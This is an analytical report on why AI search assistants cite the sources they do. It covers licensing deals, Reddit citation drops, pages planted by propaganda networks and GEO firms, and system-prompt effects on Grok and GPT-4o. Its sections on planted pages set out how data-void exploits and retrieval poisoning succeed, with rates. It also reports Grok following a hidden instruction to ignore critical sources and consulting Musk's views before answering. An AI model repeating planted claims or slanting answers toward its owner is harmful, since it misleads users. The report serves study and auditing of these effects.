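These publishers therefore did about 46% better on ChatGPT than their lead on other products would predict. General fame can't explain that difference, but the deal might not either, because OpenAI may have chosen to sign the outlets that its search already used most.

The measure is also flawed because it averages citations only over pages with at least one. Suppose a publisher has 100 pages with 10 citations each, and a deal makes another 100 pages available that get two each. The publisher's total rises from 1,000 to 1,200 citations, but its average falls from 10 to 6, so the deal would appear in the study as a loss.

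As a further check, the companies compared licensed publishers with unlicensed ones that had a similar number of citations. This is a poor way to match them, because the deal may already have raised the licensed publisher's citations. That publisher would then be paired with an unlicensed one that is naturally more popular, which would hide part of the effect. It would be better to match on audience size or citations from before the deal.

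Publishers that had deals with other companies had no such advantage. Google's AI Overviews cited Google's licensed publishers slightly less than unlicensed ones, and Perplexity cited its licensed and unlicensed publishers at about the same rate. If OpenAI's deals do raise citations, the cause is probably something OpenAI does with the content rather than the contract itself.

David Konitzny of Peec AI, a company whose software tracks AI answers, found a setting in ChatGPT's news search that marked 12 publishers as providers, according to Entrepreneur. Their articles arrived as ready-made summaries, while ordinary pages arrived as short extracts. In 1,000 cases, the summaries filled 70% of the top three positions and 23% of positions seven to ten. Chen and Koudas's shuffling experiment found that a small OpenAI model favors sources listed first, so a deal could raise a publisher's citations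 just by moving its articles up the list. The summaries could also be easier to use, or the partners' articles could be more relevant.

However, *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports no difference in how OpenAI's own index served licensed and unlicensed sites. The two findings could both be true if partners get special treatment in news search but not in the general index. A developer at OpenAI could test this by turning off the provider setting for a random half of searches.

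Partners' citations also change a lot from month to month. Infobae's *Un análisis revela que ChatGPT cita cada vez menos a Reddit* (2026) gives figures from Ahrefs, another company that sells search tracking. Partners' share of citations among ChatGPT's 200 most-cited domains rose from 7.5% in March 2026 to 15.8% in July, then fell to 12.5% in September. Part of the rise could be arithmetic, because when ChatGPT cites Wikipedia less, every other domain's share goes up even if it gains no citations.

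### Replacing the collection a model searches

Evrópuvefur, a university service in Iceland, answers the public's questions about the European Union. Before the country's August 2026 referendum on resuming EU membership talks, it tested what happens when the same questions go to a different search backend. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) put 287 questions to Google's Gemini models in two ways, first restricting the models to about 670 vetted articles from the service's archive and then letting them search the open web instead.

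With the archive, every citation went to the service's own articles, so changing the backend replaced all the sources. Adding a list of trusted domains to the web-search prompt raised those domains' share of citations only from 12% to 21%.

The archive was much less complete than web search. Its articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and expert reviewers judged that 48.5% of archive answers addressed the question, compared with 91.5% of web answers. Answers usually indicated when the archive lacked the information. Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of web answers and 6% of archive answers, but these rates aren't comparable because reviewers could flag web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but archive articles only as outdated.

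Each setup had its own prompt and search method, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the index. To isolate it for ChatGPT, a tester would record ChatGPT's queries, run them on two indexes, and have the same model answer from each set of results. Chen and Koudas sent ChatGPT's queries to Google and Bing but didn't have ChatGPT's model answer from the results.

The Icelandic study shows that a source's absence from one set of answers can be misleading. The system never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source, in 287 web-search answers. This looks just like the BBC's absence from ChatGPT. But the researchers ran the questions twice more to test the list of trusted domains, using the same model and search tool and a nearly identical prompt, and both runs cited RÚV 50 times.

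A block or a gap in the index is therefore unlikely to explain RÚV's absence, unless something changed in the few days between the runs. The other known difference was the format. The original system wrote its references as ordinary text, while the later runs had to return a structured list, and the researchers followed the redirect links in that list to the final pages. The format may have changed what the model cited, or the researchers may have counted some citations in one format that they missed in the other. The political lean of the cited outlets' audiences also changed, from right of the population in the original answers to almost exactly in line with it in the later ones.

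Even if a publisher never appears in hundreds of answers, that alone is weak evidence of a block. The evidence is stronger for the BBC because two tools from different companies left it out and OpenAI confirmed that it was honoring the publisher's choice.

### Reddit's first fall, in September 2025

Reddit has had a data deal with OpenAI since May 2024, but ChatGPT's citations of it have fallen sharply twice since then. The figures for both falls come from companies that sell tracking of AI answers. Semrush followed more than 230,000 prompts for *The Most-Cited Domains in AI* (2025) and found that the share of ChatGPT responses citing Reddit fell from about 60% in early August 2025 to about 10% by mid-September. Klonick and DiResta (2026) report in *Invisible Source Skew* that Reddit's share of all citations fell from roughly 10% to 2%. The two sets of figures differ because one response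 can contain many citations.

The best-known explanation is a change at Google. Until about September 11, anyone could add "num=100" to the address of a Google search and get 100 results at once. Companies that collect Google results used this option, and OpenAI reportedly bought results from such companies. After Google removed the option, these companies could no longer easily get more than the first 10 or 20 results. Reddit threads often rank lower than that, so they may have stopped reaching ChatGPT. Under this explanation, neither OpenAI nor Reddit changed anything, and the model's preferences stayed the same.

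The timing fits, but the size of the fall is hard to explain. In Semrush's data, only 34% of Reddit's Google rankings were between positions 21 and 100. If every ranking had been equally likely to lead to a citation, losing all of these would have cut Reddit's citations by about a third, but they fell by more than 80%. The calculation is rough, since some suppliers may have kept only the top ten results, and people's Google searches differ from ChatGPT's. But Wikipedia's citations also fell, from about 55% of responses to less than 20%, even though it usually ranks high on Google.

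Reddit's citations were steadier on Google's AI Mode and Perplexity than on ChatGPT. That makes a general cause, such as Reddit blocking all AI companies, unlikely. It is consistent with either a change in ChatGPT's supply of search results or a decision by OpenAI. Semrush's head of AI visibility believes that OpenAI reduced its reliance on a few sites to make ChatGPT harder to manipulate, but he offers no direct evidence.

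A better test would compare many websites. If the loss of lower-ranked results was the cause, sites with more of their rankings below position 20 should have lost more citations, and sites that nearly always rank in the top ten should have lost few or none. If OpenAI was limiting its most-cited sites, the losses should instead depend on how often ChatGPT had cited each site before.

### Reddit's second fall, in August 2026

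The next large change went in the opposite direction. When ChatGPT switched to GPT-5.5 in May 2026, its citations of Reddit rose by 59%, according to SISTRIX, which sells prompt tracking and collected 100,000 German-language answers a day. SISTRIX's measure of daily change in citation patterns jumped from the normal 1–2% to 47%. Search Engine Journal's *GPT-5.5 Update Changes How ChatGPT Cites Sources* notes that SISTRIX itself calls this a correlation. OpenAI could have changed the search tool on the same day as the model.

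In August, Reddit's citations fell again. Promptwatch, another tracking company, found that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations averaged 3.83% from July 18 to August 7 and 0.52% from August 14 to 17, a drop of 86%. Promptwatch warned that its data showed when the change happened and not why, and that it couldn't rule out a fault in its own data collection, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations*. Reddit's citations also fell by 31% on Google's AI Mode. If whatever caused that fall affected ChatGPT equally, ChatGPT's own additional drop was about 80%:

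$$1 - \frac{0.52 / 3.83}{1 - 0.31} \approx 0.80$$

A fault at Promptwatch probably isn't the whole explanation. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* reports that Ahrefs also recorded a large fall, from 19.1% of US ChatGPT answers in March to 2.3% in September, but these figures don't confirm the August dates.

One suspected cause was a change in how ChatGPT searches. On August 8, the share of its searches restricted to a single website jumped from 0.37% to 16.8%. Many of these searches go to companies' own sites, which could leave less room for Reddit. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, connects the jump with an update to GPT-5.6. In Search Engine Journal's *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries*, a search analyst suggests OpenAI uses these searches to avoid spam and find better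 sources.

The dates fit only part of the fall in Reddit's citations. Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* describes Reddit's share dropping from the high threes to about 2.5% on August 8, then below 1% on August 14. The share of single-site searches barely changed between those dates, so it can't explain the second drop on its own. Willison looked for a new instruction about Reddit in leaked copies of ChatGPT's system prompt and found none, although the leaks may be out of date.

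Other analysts blamed a lack of access to Reddit. One noticed that Bing had stopped showing Reddit for ordinary commercial searches and assumed that ChatGPT relied on Bing. Another suspected Reddit's restrictions on crawlers. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* tested both ideas by recording ChatGPT's search traffic. Bing showed no Reddit pages for a query about selling on Whatnot, a shopping app, but ChatGPT retrieved 48 Reddit threads, and six of its eight citations were to those threads. For a question about customer-support software, it retrieved 84 threads and cited none.

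ChatGPT clearly still had access to Reddit without depending on Bing. The 84 uncited threads suggest that Reddit lost citations when the model chose which pages to cite, but the test covered only four queries on one account, all after the fall. The earlier GPT-5.2 also rarely cited the Reddit pages it retrieved. In an Ahrefs analysis of 1.4 million prompts, it cited only 1.93% of the pages it retrieved from a dedicated Reddit source, compared with about half of all retrieved pages (Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Often Retrieves But Rarely Cites Reddit Pages, Data Shows*).

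To tell whether the August loss occurred in retrieval or selection, a tester would need the retrieved and cited pages for the same questions from before and after August 14. Outsiders would still not know whether OpenAI meant to reduce Reddit's role or did so as a side effect of another change.

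## Pages planted to influence AI answers

Some governments plant web pages to spread propaganda, and some companies plant them to sell products, hoping that AI systems will find the pages and repeat their content. When an answer repeats a planted claim, the planted page may not be the cause, because the claim could also be on other sites, in the model's training data or in the question itself.

### Present, absent and neutral pages

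To find out whether a page influences an answer, a tester can save the search results for a question and have the model answer from three versions of them:

1. The suspect page is present.
2. The suspect page is absent, and the pages below it move up.
3. A neutral page of the same length takes its place in the list.

Suppose the answer repeats the suspect claim 40% of the time with the page present, 15% with it removed and 5% with a neutral page in its place. Removing the page lowers the rate by only 25 points, although its content accounts for 35, because another page then enters the list and sometimes contains the same claim. Substituting the neutral page leaves every other page where it was.

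This replay doesn't show how often a live search would return the page. Let $r$ be the chance that it does, $u$ the chance that the answer repeats the claim in that case, and $b$ the chance that it repeats the claim otherwise. Publishing the page then raises the rate by

$$\left[r u + (1-r)\,b\right] - b = r\,(u - b)$$

If $u$ is 40%, $b$ is 15% and the search returns the page in one run out of ten, the effect is only 2.5 percentage points.

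Models tend to use an unreliable page once they have it. *The SMeL Test* (2025) had models summarize two sources and told them to ignore the unreliable one. According to an AI grader, a Reddit source still influenced 61% of the summaries by OpenAI's o3 when the other source was Encyclopedia Britannica, and 87% when it was *The New York Times*. Newer models may do better.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, came closest to comparing AI answers with and without a particular page on the live web. They invented 56 harmless claims, such as that small aircraft are always red, checked that ChatGPT found little or nothing about them, and then published one page per claim. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in three different tones. Of the 504 answers, 31% cited the page, listed it as a source or used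 its content. Since the pages contained made-up names and figures that existed nowhere else, the rate without them would have been close to zero.

The result depended heavily on how visible the page's website was to search engines:

| Visibility | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| Medium | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| Low | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers produced all the pages in the same way, so the zeros probably occurred because the searches never returned the low-visibility pages, not because the models read and rejected them. The difference between high and medium visibility was large for Gemini and absent for ChatGPT, which is consistent with the two using different search systems. However, each visibility level covered different claims, and some claims were much easier to spread than others.

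Only 27% of the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page's content expressed any doubt about it.

These figures show how much a page can influence AI answers when it has almost no competition. Guerra and colleagues didn't test well-covered topics or include a neutral page.

The BBC journalist Thomas Germain ran an informal version of this test in 2026, which hints at what happens when planted pages compete. He wrote on his personal website that he was the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim, he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a page that ranked her first, but the AI answer still named Germain. He thinks the main reason was that other pages had repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article explaining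 that it was false. That is plausible, but the two pages were also on different websites, which may have affected the result.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin content in many languages. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims in 33% of their answers. They concluded that the network was deliberately placing its content in the material that chatbots retrieve.

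NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims, using three styles of question for each claim, for a total of 450 answers. According to UNITED24 Media, all ten chatbots repeated some of the claims, and seven cited Pravda pages directly. Shumlianskyi (2025) reports in *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* that 18% of the answers were refusals or otherwise didn't address the claim.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok four times each from Britain and from Switzerland, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited the Pravda network. They attribute the citations mainly to data voids, which are topics with so little reliable coverage that a search has few other pages to return.

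Their evidence is the distribution of the 34 answers that cited Pravda:

| Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| 5 from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| 5 matching obscure Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |
| 3 about widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

The overall rate of 8% therefore depends partly on the mix of questions. With the same chatbots on the same day, an audit could have reported 0% by asking only about famous falsehoods or 13% by asking only about obscure ones.

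The headline figures also count different things, so the mix doesn't fully explain the gap with NewsGuard. NewsGuard's 33% covers answers that repeated a false claim, whether or not they cited Pravda. Alyukov and colleagues' 8% covers the 34 answers that cited Pravda, only four of which used a Pravda link to support the claim. The researchers also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, which makes it hard to find out what else differed.

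The wording of a question also affects which sources chatbots cite. The Odessa Journal reported that, in an audit of chatbots and Russian state media, about 25% of answers to questions with a manipulative slant cited state-linked or pro-Kremlin sources, compared with just over 10% for neutral questions.

### Audits from 2026

Two audits from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. But in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, the Global Disinformation Index found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in 70% and 71% of their answers, respectively.

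GDI deliberately chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media don't cover. NewsGuard had already fact-checked every claim in the NPR test, so those topics were less likely to have no reliable coverage at all. GDI also counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it named the source and added a warning. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. These shares of all answers are closer to what most people would call a failure rate.

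GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. The answers ranged from reporting no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

NPR also checked ordinary search engines and found that the chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines listed them. The chatbots therefore don't seem to have favored these sites much beyond what a search returns. In a German test, chatbots cited the Pravda network for only two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

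The British think tank Demos studied a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Miller (2026), a co-author of the Demos report, writes in *AI Manipulation* that of 3,000 answers from five models, 16.6% served the operation's aim and 30.9% discussed its claims without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. Euronews (2026) reports that another 52% rejected or debunked the claims.

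Demos also found that 98% of the operation's audited pages set no limit on how much text AI crawlers could extract. Miller treats this as a sign that the operation designed the pages for machines. The evidence would be stronger if Demos had compared them with ordinary news sites, since many sites set no such limit. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a critical blog post, accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about made-up stories, but disputes that this shows deliberate rigging.

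### Deliberate influence or a data void

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if Russia had successfully influenced chatbots on purpose, Pravda citations would appear across all kinds of questions. This is the weakest step in their argument, because even a deliberate campaign would do best where it had little competition. Citations on obscure topics therefore don't rule out such a campaign.

They acknowledge that they can't rule out a campaign aimed at data voids. They consider it unlikely because Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the subject. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without targeting them. In *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, also blames data voids. The two explanations are compatible, since someone can publish a page to influence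 AI systems and succeed only because nobody else has covered the topic.

An experiment could measure what the network and the void each contribute. The tester would take saved search results for obscure claims and change two things, giving four conditions:

| | No reliable page on the claim | Reliable page added |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda pages present | A | B |
| Neutral pages in their place | C | D |

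If the model repeats the claim as often in C as in A, the Pravda pages aren't the cause, and the claim must come from other pages, the question or training. If the model repeats it often in A but rarely in C, the Pravda pages influence the answer. If the model also repeats it rarely in B, they do so only because reliable pages are missing, and either removing the Pravda pages or adding a reliable one would fix the answer.

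GDI ran part of this experiment by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. The list cut the number of answers with those sites in the search results from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim was similar, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. With so few answers, the margin of error on this 9-point difference is about 22 points, so the list could have had a moderate effect in either direction. GDI reported this inconclusive result even though it licenses such lists.

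One likely reason is that excluding a site doesn't exclude its claims. *SWARM* (2026) is a dataset of 2,183 search results in nine languages that trained people checked for support of Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist missed most of the pages that supported these narratives because many were on mainstream sites. When GDI excluded the 191 sites, other pages with the same claim may have moved up. Replacing the excluded pages with neutral ones in the same positions would have prevented this.

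NewsGuard says that adding its data to commercial models eliminated false claims, while the ten leading chatbots repeated Russian disinformation in a fifth of answers. But this compares different systems, not the same model with and without the data.

Documents are better evidence of why someone published a page, which none of these experiments can show. Bloomberg obtained 73 documents about the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions, according to Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*. They include a plan for about 200,000 web pages in Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms. The plan shows that a Russian organization other than the Pravda network intended to influence AI answers, but not that the pages had any effect. The researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" for Pravda's activities were more careful than many headline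 writers, and wrote only of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

### Optimizing pages for AI answers

Companies edit their pages to appear more often in AI answers, a practice called generative engine optimization (GEO). Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in 2023–24. In their experiments, they rewrote a page and measured how visible it became in answers generated from a given set of sources. Adding citations to a page in fifth place raised its visibility by up to 115%, according to Guerra and colleagues.

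The 115% increase is relative, so a page that supplied 4% of an answer would then supply 8.6%. With a fixed set of sources, any share that one page gains comes from the others, so the benefit could shrink or vanish if every competitor made the same edits.

Chen and Koudas report that a more recent benchmark found most such methods ineffective or harmful, while conventional search engine optimization still worked. This makes sense if getting a page into the search results, and near the top, matters more than how the model responds to the page's style.

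Tests with a fixed set of sources leave out that step. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, points out that such a test gives every page a 100% chance of reaching the model. Let $e$ be the real chance that a page reaches the model and $s$ the chance that the model then cites it. If an edit changes these from $e_0$ and $s_0$ to $e_1$ and $s_1$, its effect on a live engine is

$$e_1 s_1 - e_0 s_0$$

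Suppose an edit raises $s$ from 20% to 40%. A test with fixed sources would measure a gain of 20 points. If the page reaches the model in 10% of live runs, both before and after the edit, the gain across all live runs is 2 points.

Fixed-source tests therefore overstate the gain in percentage points when an edit doesn't affect retrieval. If the same edit also affected retrieval, raising $e$ from 10% to 30%, the live citation rate would go from 2% to 12%. That is still a smaller gain in points than in the test, but the live rate would be six times as high, while the rate in the test only doubled. Tannenbaum concludes only that fixed-source tests can't determine the live effect.

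Tannenbaum also compared the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity cited for the same questions on the same day in June 2026. In 85% of comparisons between two engines, they had no cited page in common. Daily variation can't explain this, since each engine's citations on consecutive days were about 42 times more similar than those of two different engines on one day. An edit that helps on one engine may therefore do nothing on another that never retrieves the page. The sample was 15 questions about AI-visibility software, and he works for a company in that business.

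Guerra and colleagues used their planted pages to run a live test of page features. They first looked at about 5,000 existing pages and found that ChatGPT's search was more likely to return those with features such as statistics and accurate technical terms. They then included five promising features in 46 of their 56 planted pages and left them out of the other ten. The features had no detectable effect, and the researchers could rule out a doubling of the odds of success.

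The apparent benefit on existing pages may have come from something else about those pages, as it did for the FAQ blocks that Chen and Koudas studied. But a page in a data void has little competition, so its features have little chance to matter. They might matter more when ten good pages compete.

### Search results or training data

A planted page can influence an AI system through its search results or its training data, and the term "LLM grooming" covers both. A retrieved page can change an answer within hours and stops having a direct effect once the search no longer returns it. A page in the training data can affect only models trained after it was published, but it can keep influencing them after its owner deletes it.

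Switching search off, as Chen and Koudas did to measure models' priors, helps to show whether a false claim comes from search results or from training. If the claim appears only with search on, the search results are probably responsible. If it still appears with search off, it may come from training, or the model may just be agreeing with the question. The tester can check by asking about a similar claim that nobody has published. If the model agrees with that claim just as often, its agreement with the original claim isn't evidence that planted pages influenced its training.

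The test can miss some of the influence of training. A false belief learned in training could shape the model's search queries, as familiar brands shaped ChatGPT's, so the claim might appear only when search is on.

Dates can also help show whether a claim came from training data or a web search. ChatGPT repeated Germain's claim within a day, far too soon for a new model to have learned it in training. NewsGuard's 2025 audit covered claims dating back to April 2022, so the older ones could have reached the chatbots through either route. The 33% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the problem came from training data.

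*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other EU-sanctioned sites from its training data, citing the NewsGuard audit as one reason. To measure whether the filtering helped, they would need to train a second copy on the unfiltered data and ask both models the same questions with search off.

Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, and his colleagues found that training a model on fact-checking articles may greatly improve its answers about false claims, NPR reports. A model trained this way could reject a planted page even when its search returns nothing else.

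## System prompts and the identity they give a model

A deployer can bias which sources an assistant uses with one sentence in the system prompt. In February 2025, users of Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's xAI, found this instruction in its prompt: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". In July 2025, Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions, but nobody found an instruction to do so.

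It is fairly clear that a line in Grok's system prompt caused the February skew. Users could read the prompt, and xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). He said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk wasn't involved, and that xAI removed it once people pointed it out. Even if his account is right, the cause lies with xAI as the deployer, because it controls the system prompt.

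The size of the effect is less clear. When Fortune, Nolan's magazine, asked Grok about Musk, Grok said that he does amplify disinformation. That is consistent with xAI having removed the line, but it is only one answer, and there is no answer to the same question from when the line was in place. A label swap wouldn't have detected this skew, because the instruction excluded articles for what they reported, regardless of who published them.

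### Grok 4 searches for Musk's views

In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) asked Grok 4, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." Grok searched the web for Elon Musk's stance, then searched X, his social network, for his posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, and answered "Israel". In its written reasoning, Grok described Musk's stance as useful context because of his influence.

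Willison got this result on his first attempt and knew of two other people who had seen Grok search for Musk's views. A fourth user reported that Grok instead searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". Even if these four reports were a random sample, the 95% interval for how often Grok searches for Musk's views would run from 19% to 99%. The sample wasn't random, since people are more likely to share a run in which Grok does this.

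Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which Willison posted on GitHub (simonw, 2025). The prompt's instructions for controversial questions were to find sources that represent all sides and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Neither the prompt nor the search tool's instructions, which Willison asked for separately, mentioned Musk.

Willison's best guess was that the cause was the model's identity. The prompt began "You are Grok 4 built by xAI", and the model had learned in training that Musk owns xAI. When asked for its opinion, it looked for Musk's. Willison thought there was a good chance that xAI hadn't intended this.

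Other lines may have contributed. The prompt encouraged deep searches of X, including the activity of specific users, and its warning about media bias could have made news sites seem less suitable. These lines could explain why Grok searched someone's posts, and the identity line could explain why it chose Musk's.

Willison also tried another user's suggestion, replacing "Who do you support" with "Who should one support". Grok ran three web searches and two X searches, then wrote a long comparison of both sides instead of the requested one-word answer. Willison doesn't mention any search for Musk's views in this run. This supports the identity explanation, because only the original question was about Grok's own opinion. But he reports only one run with the new wording, and Grok's behavior varied even with the old one.

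According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), Grok looked up Musk's views for questions about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment as well as Israel, but not for one about the best type of mango. The Decoder infers from this that Grok consulted his views only for political or social judgments. A political question that didn't ask for an opinion would have been a better comparison, because the mango question differs from the others in too many ways.

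### Why the fix doesn't identify the cause

On July 15, xAI gave much the same explanation as Willison. It said that when someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion but that it was Grok 4 from xAI, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The company added a line to the system prompt stating that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

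It is tempting to conclude that the system prompt was the problem, since changing it was the solution. But an instruction can suppress a behavior whatever caused it. Let $M$ be a search for Musk's views. The fix compares

$$\Delta_{\text{fix}} = P(M \mid \text{old prompt}) - P(M \mid \text{old prompt with the new line})$$

while the identity explanation is about

$$\Delta_{\text{identity}} = P(M \mid \text{old prompt}) - P(M \mid \text{old prompt without the identity line})$$

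Suppose Grok searched for Musk's views in 60% of runs under the old prompt, and the new line reduced this to zero. The fix lowers the rate by 60 points whether the identity line caused the searches or training alone had taught the model to consult Musk. Removing the identity line would also lower the rate by 60 points in the first case, but would change nothing in the second.

The February change was a better test in principle, because xAI removed the line suspected of causing the behavior instead of adding an instruction against it. If someone had recorded Grok's answers to the same questions before and after the change, the difference would have been good evidence of the line's effect.

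The July fix also had several parts. According to The Decoder, a comment in the prompt two days earlier read "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", so xAI apparently thought the model was at least part of the cause. In a July 15 post, Willison (2025) describes a separate change, which added instructions for Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, behavior or preferences, and to avoid searching the web or X when asked about them. "Who do you support" could count as a question about Grok's preferences, so this change might have ended the searches for Musk by stopping Grok from searching at all on that question.

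A proper test would have changed only the identity line:

| Identity in the system prompt | Expected if the line is the cause | Expected if training alone is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, built by xAI | Often searches for Musk's views | Often searches for Musk's views |
| None | Rarely searches for them | Often searches for them |
| Another company's model | Searches for that company's views or its leader's | Still searches for Musk's views |

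Replacing the identity line in the system prompt is more informative than removing it. A model can learn its own name in training, so it might still act as Grok without the line. Giving it a different company's name shows whether its searches change with the identity in the prompt.

Each condition would need many runs on several political questions. Outsiders could have done some of this, because they can run Grok 4 under a system prompt of their choice. Kröger and Barkett (2025) did so in *Don't Change My View*, using xAI's published prompt and an altered copy. But outsiders would also have needed to give the model a search tool like the one in the app.

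### Giving GPT-4o a different identity

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) used this kind of test to check whether models favor themselves. They gave a model a list of good words, such as "love" and "peace", and bad words, such as "hate" and "war", and asked it to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. The score was the share of words the model assigned in its own favor, by pairing its own name with a good word or its rival's name with a bad one. A score of 0.5 indicates no preference.

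On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o scored 0.98 against Gemini and 0.90 against Claude. Through the API, its scores were 0.53 and 0.51, neither significantly different from 0.5. The researchers suspected that the API version couldn't identify itself. When they asked GPT-4o through the API which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0.

They then added one line to the API's system prompt, telling the model either that it was ChatGPT or that it was the rival. They also repeated the test with the names of companies and their chief executives. The table shows GPT-4o's scores:

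| Comparison | Website | API, no identity | API, told it is ChatGPT | API, told it is the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT over Gemini | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| GPT over Claude | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| OpenAI over Google | – | – | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| OpenAI over Anthropic | – | – | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Sam Altman over Sundar Pichai | – | – | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Sam Altman over Dario Amodei | – | – | 0.80 | 0.67 |

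The true identity restored the preference to about its level on the website, and the false one reversed it. This is strong evidence that an identity line is enough to cause the preference. The line is likely the whole cause on the website too, because the scores match closely, but nobody outside OpenAI could remove it there to confirm this.

The averages near 0.5 don't mean that GPT-4o was neutral in each run. To calculate the size of the effects, Lehr and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1 and divided the average by the standard deviation. For GPT over Gemini without an identity, this gave 0.058, so the standard deviation was

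$$\frac{2 \times (0.527 - 0.5)}{0.058} \approx 0.93$$

The largest possible value is about 1, which occurs when every run gives one name all the good words and the other all the bad ones. GPT-4o therefore usually favored one name, but which one varied from run to run. The identity line mostly determined which name it favored. A tester who ran the API version only once would probably have seen a strong preference for one model and could easily have mistaken it for a stable preference.

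Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference for Gemini over GPT shrank to 0.56 but didn't reverse when the prompt said it was ChatGPT. Models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families also favored themselves under their true identity, and a false identity weakened or reversed that preference.

### Priming, role-play and reputation

The identity line contains the model's name, and seeing the name might be enough to make the model associate it with good words. To test this, Lehr and colleagues used lines such as "You are not ChatGPT", which contain the same name but deny the identity. These lines didn't produce the same preference for GPT, and often increased the preference for the other model, so the name alone can't explain the effect.

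The model may also have been playing a role, favoring ChatGPT because it thought ChatGPT would favor itself. The researchers added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, reasoning that a model playing a role would now play an unbiased one. Gemini's preference didn't change, and GPT-4o's weakened only slightly.

This control is weaker than the one for priming. Khan's and Dai's teams found that similar instructions did little to change models' preferences among news outlets, in tests where the models weren't playing a role. If such instructions rarely work, their failure here is little evidence about whether role-play causes the bias. Lehr and colleagues also replaced the names with pronouns and gave the models no identity, and both models still paired words like "me" with good words. Lehr's team sees this as evidence of an underlying link between "self" and "good", which the identity line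 attaches to a name. The models could have learned this link from the way people write about themselves.

Reputation can't be the full explanation either. When the researchers told the model in its prompt that it was Kingo, an AI system they had invented, it favored Kingo and Kingo's invented maker, Ramp AI. The model can't have learned about either in training.

The effect was much weaker for chief executives. Even when identified as ChatGPT, GPT-4o favored Google's Pichai over OpenAI's Altman, and Gemini's preference for Pichai barely depended on the identity it was given. A well-known person's existing reputation seems to limit the effect of the identity line. Lehr and colleagues didn't test Grok, and it is risky to apply their results to Grok and Musk because Musk is more famous than any of these executives.

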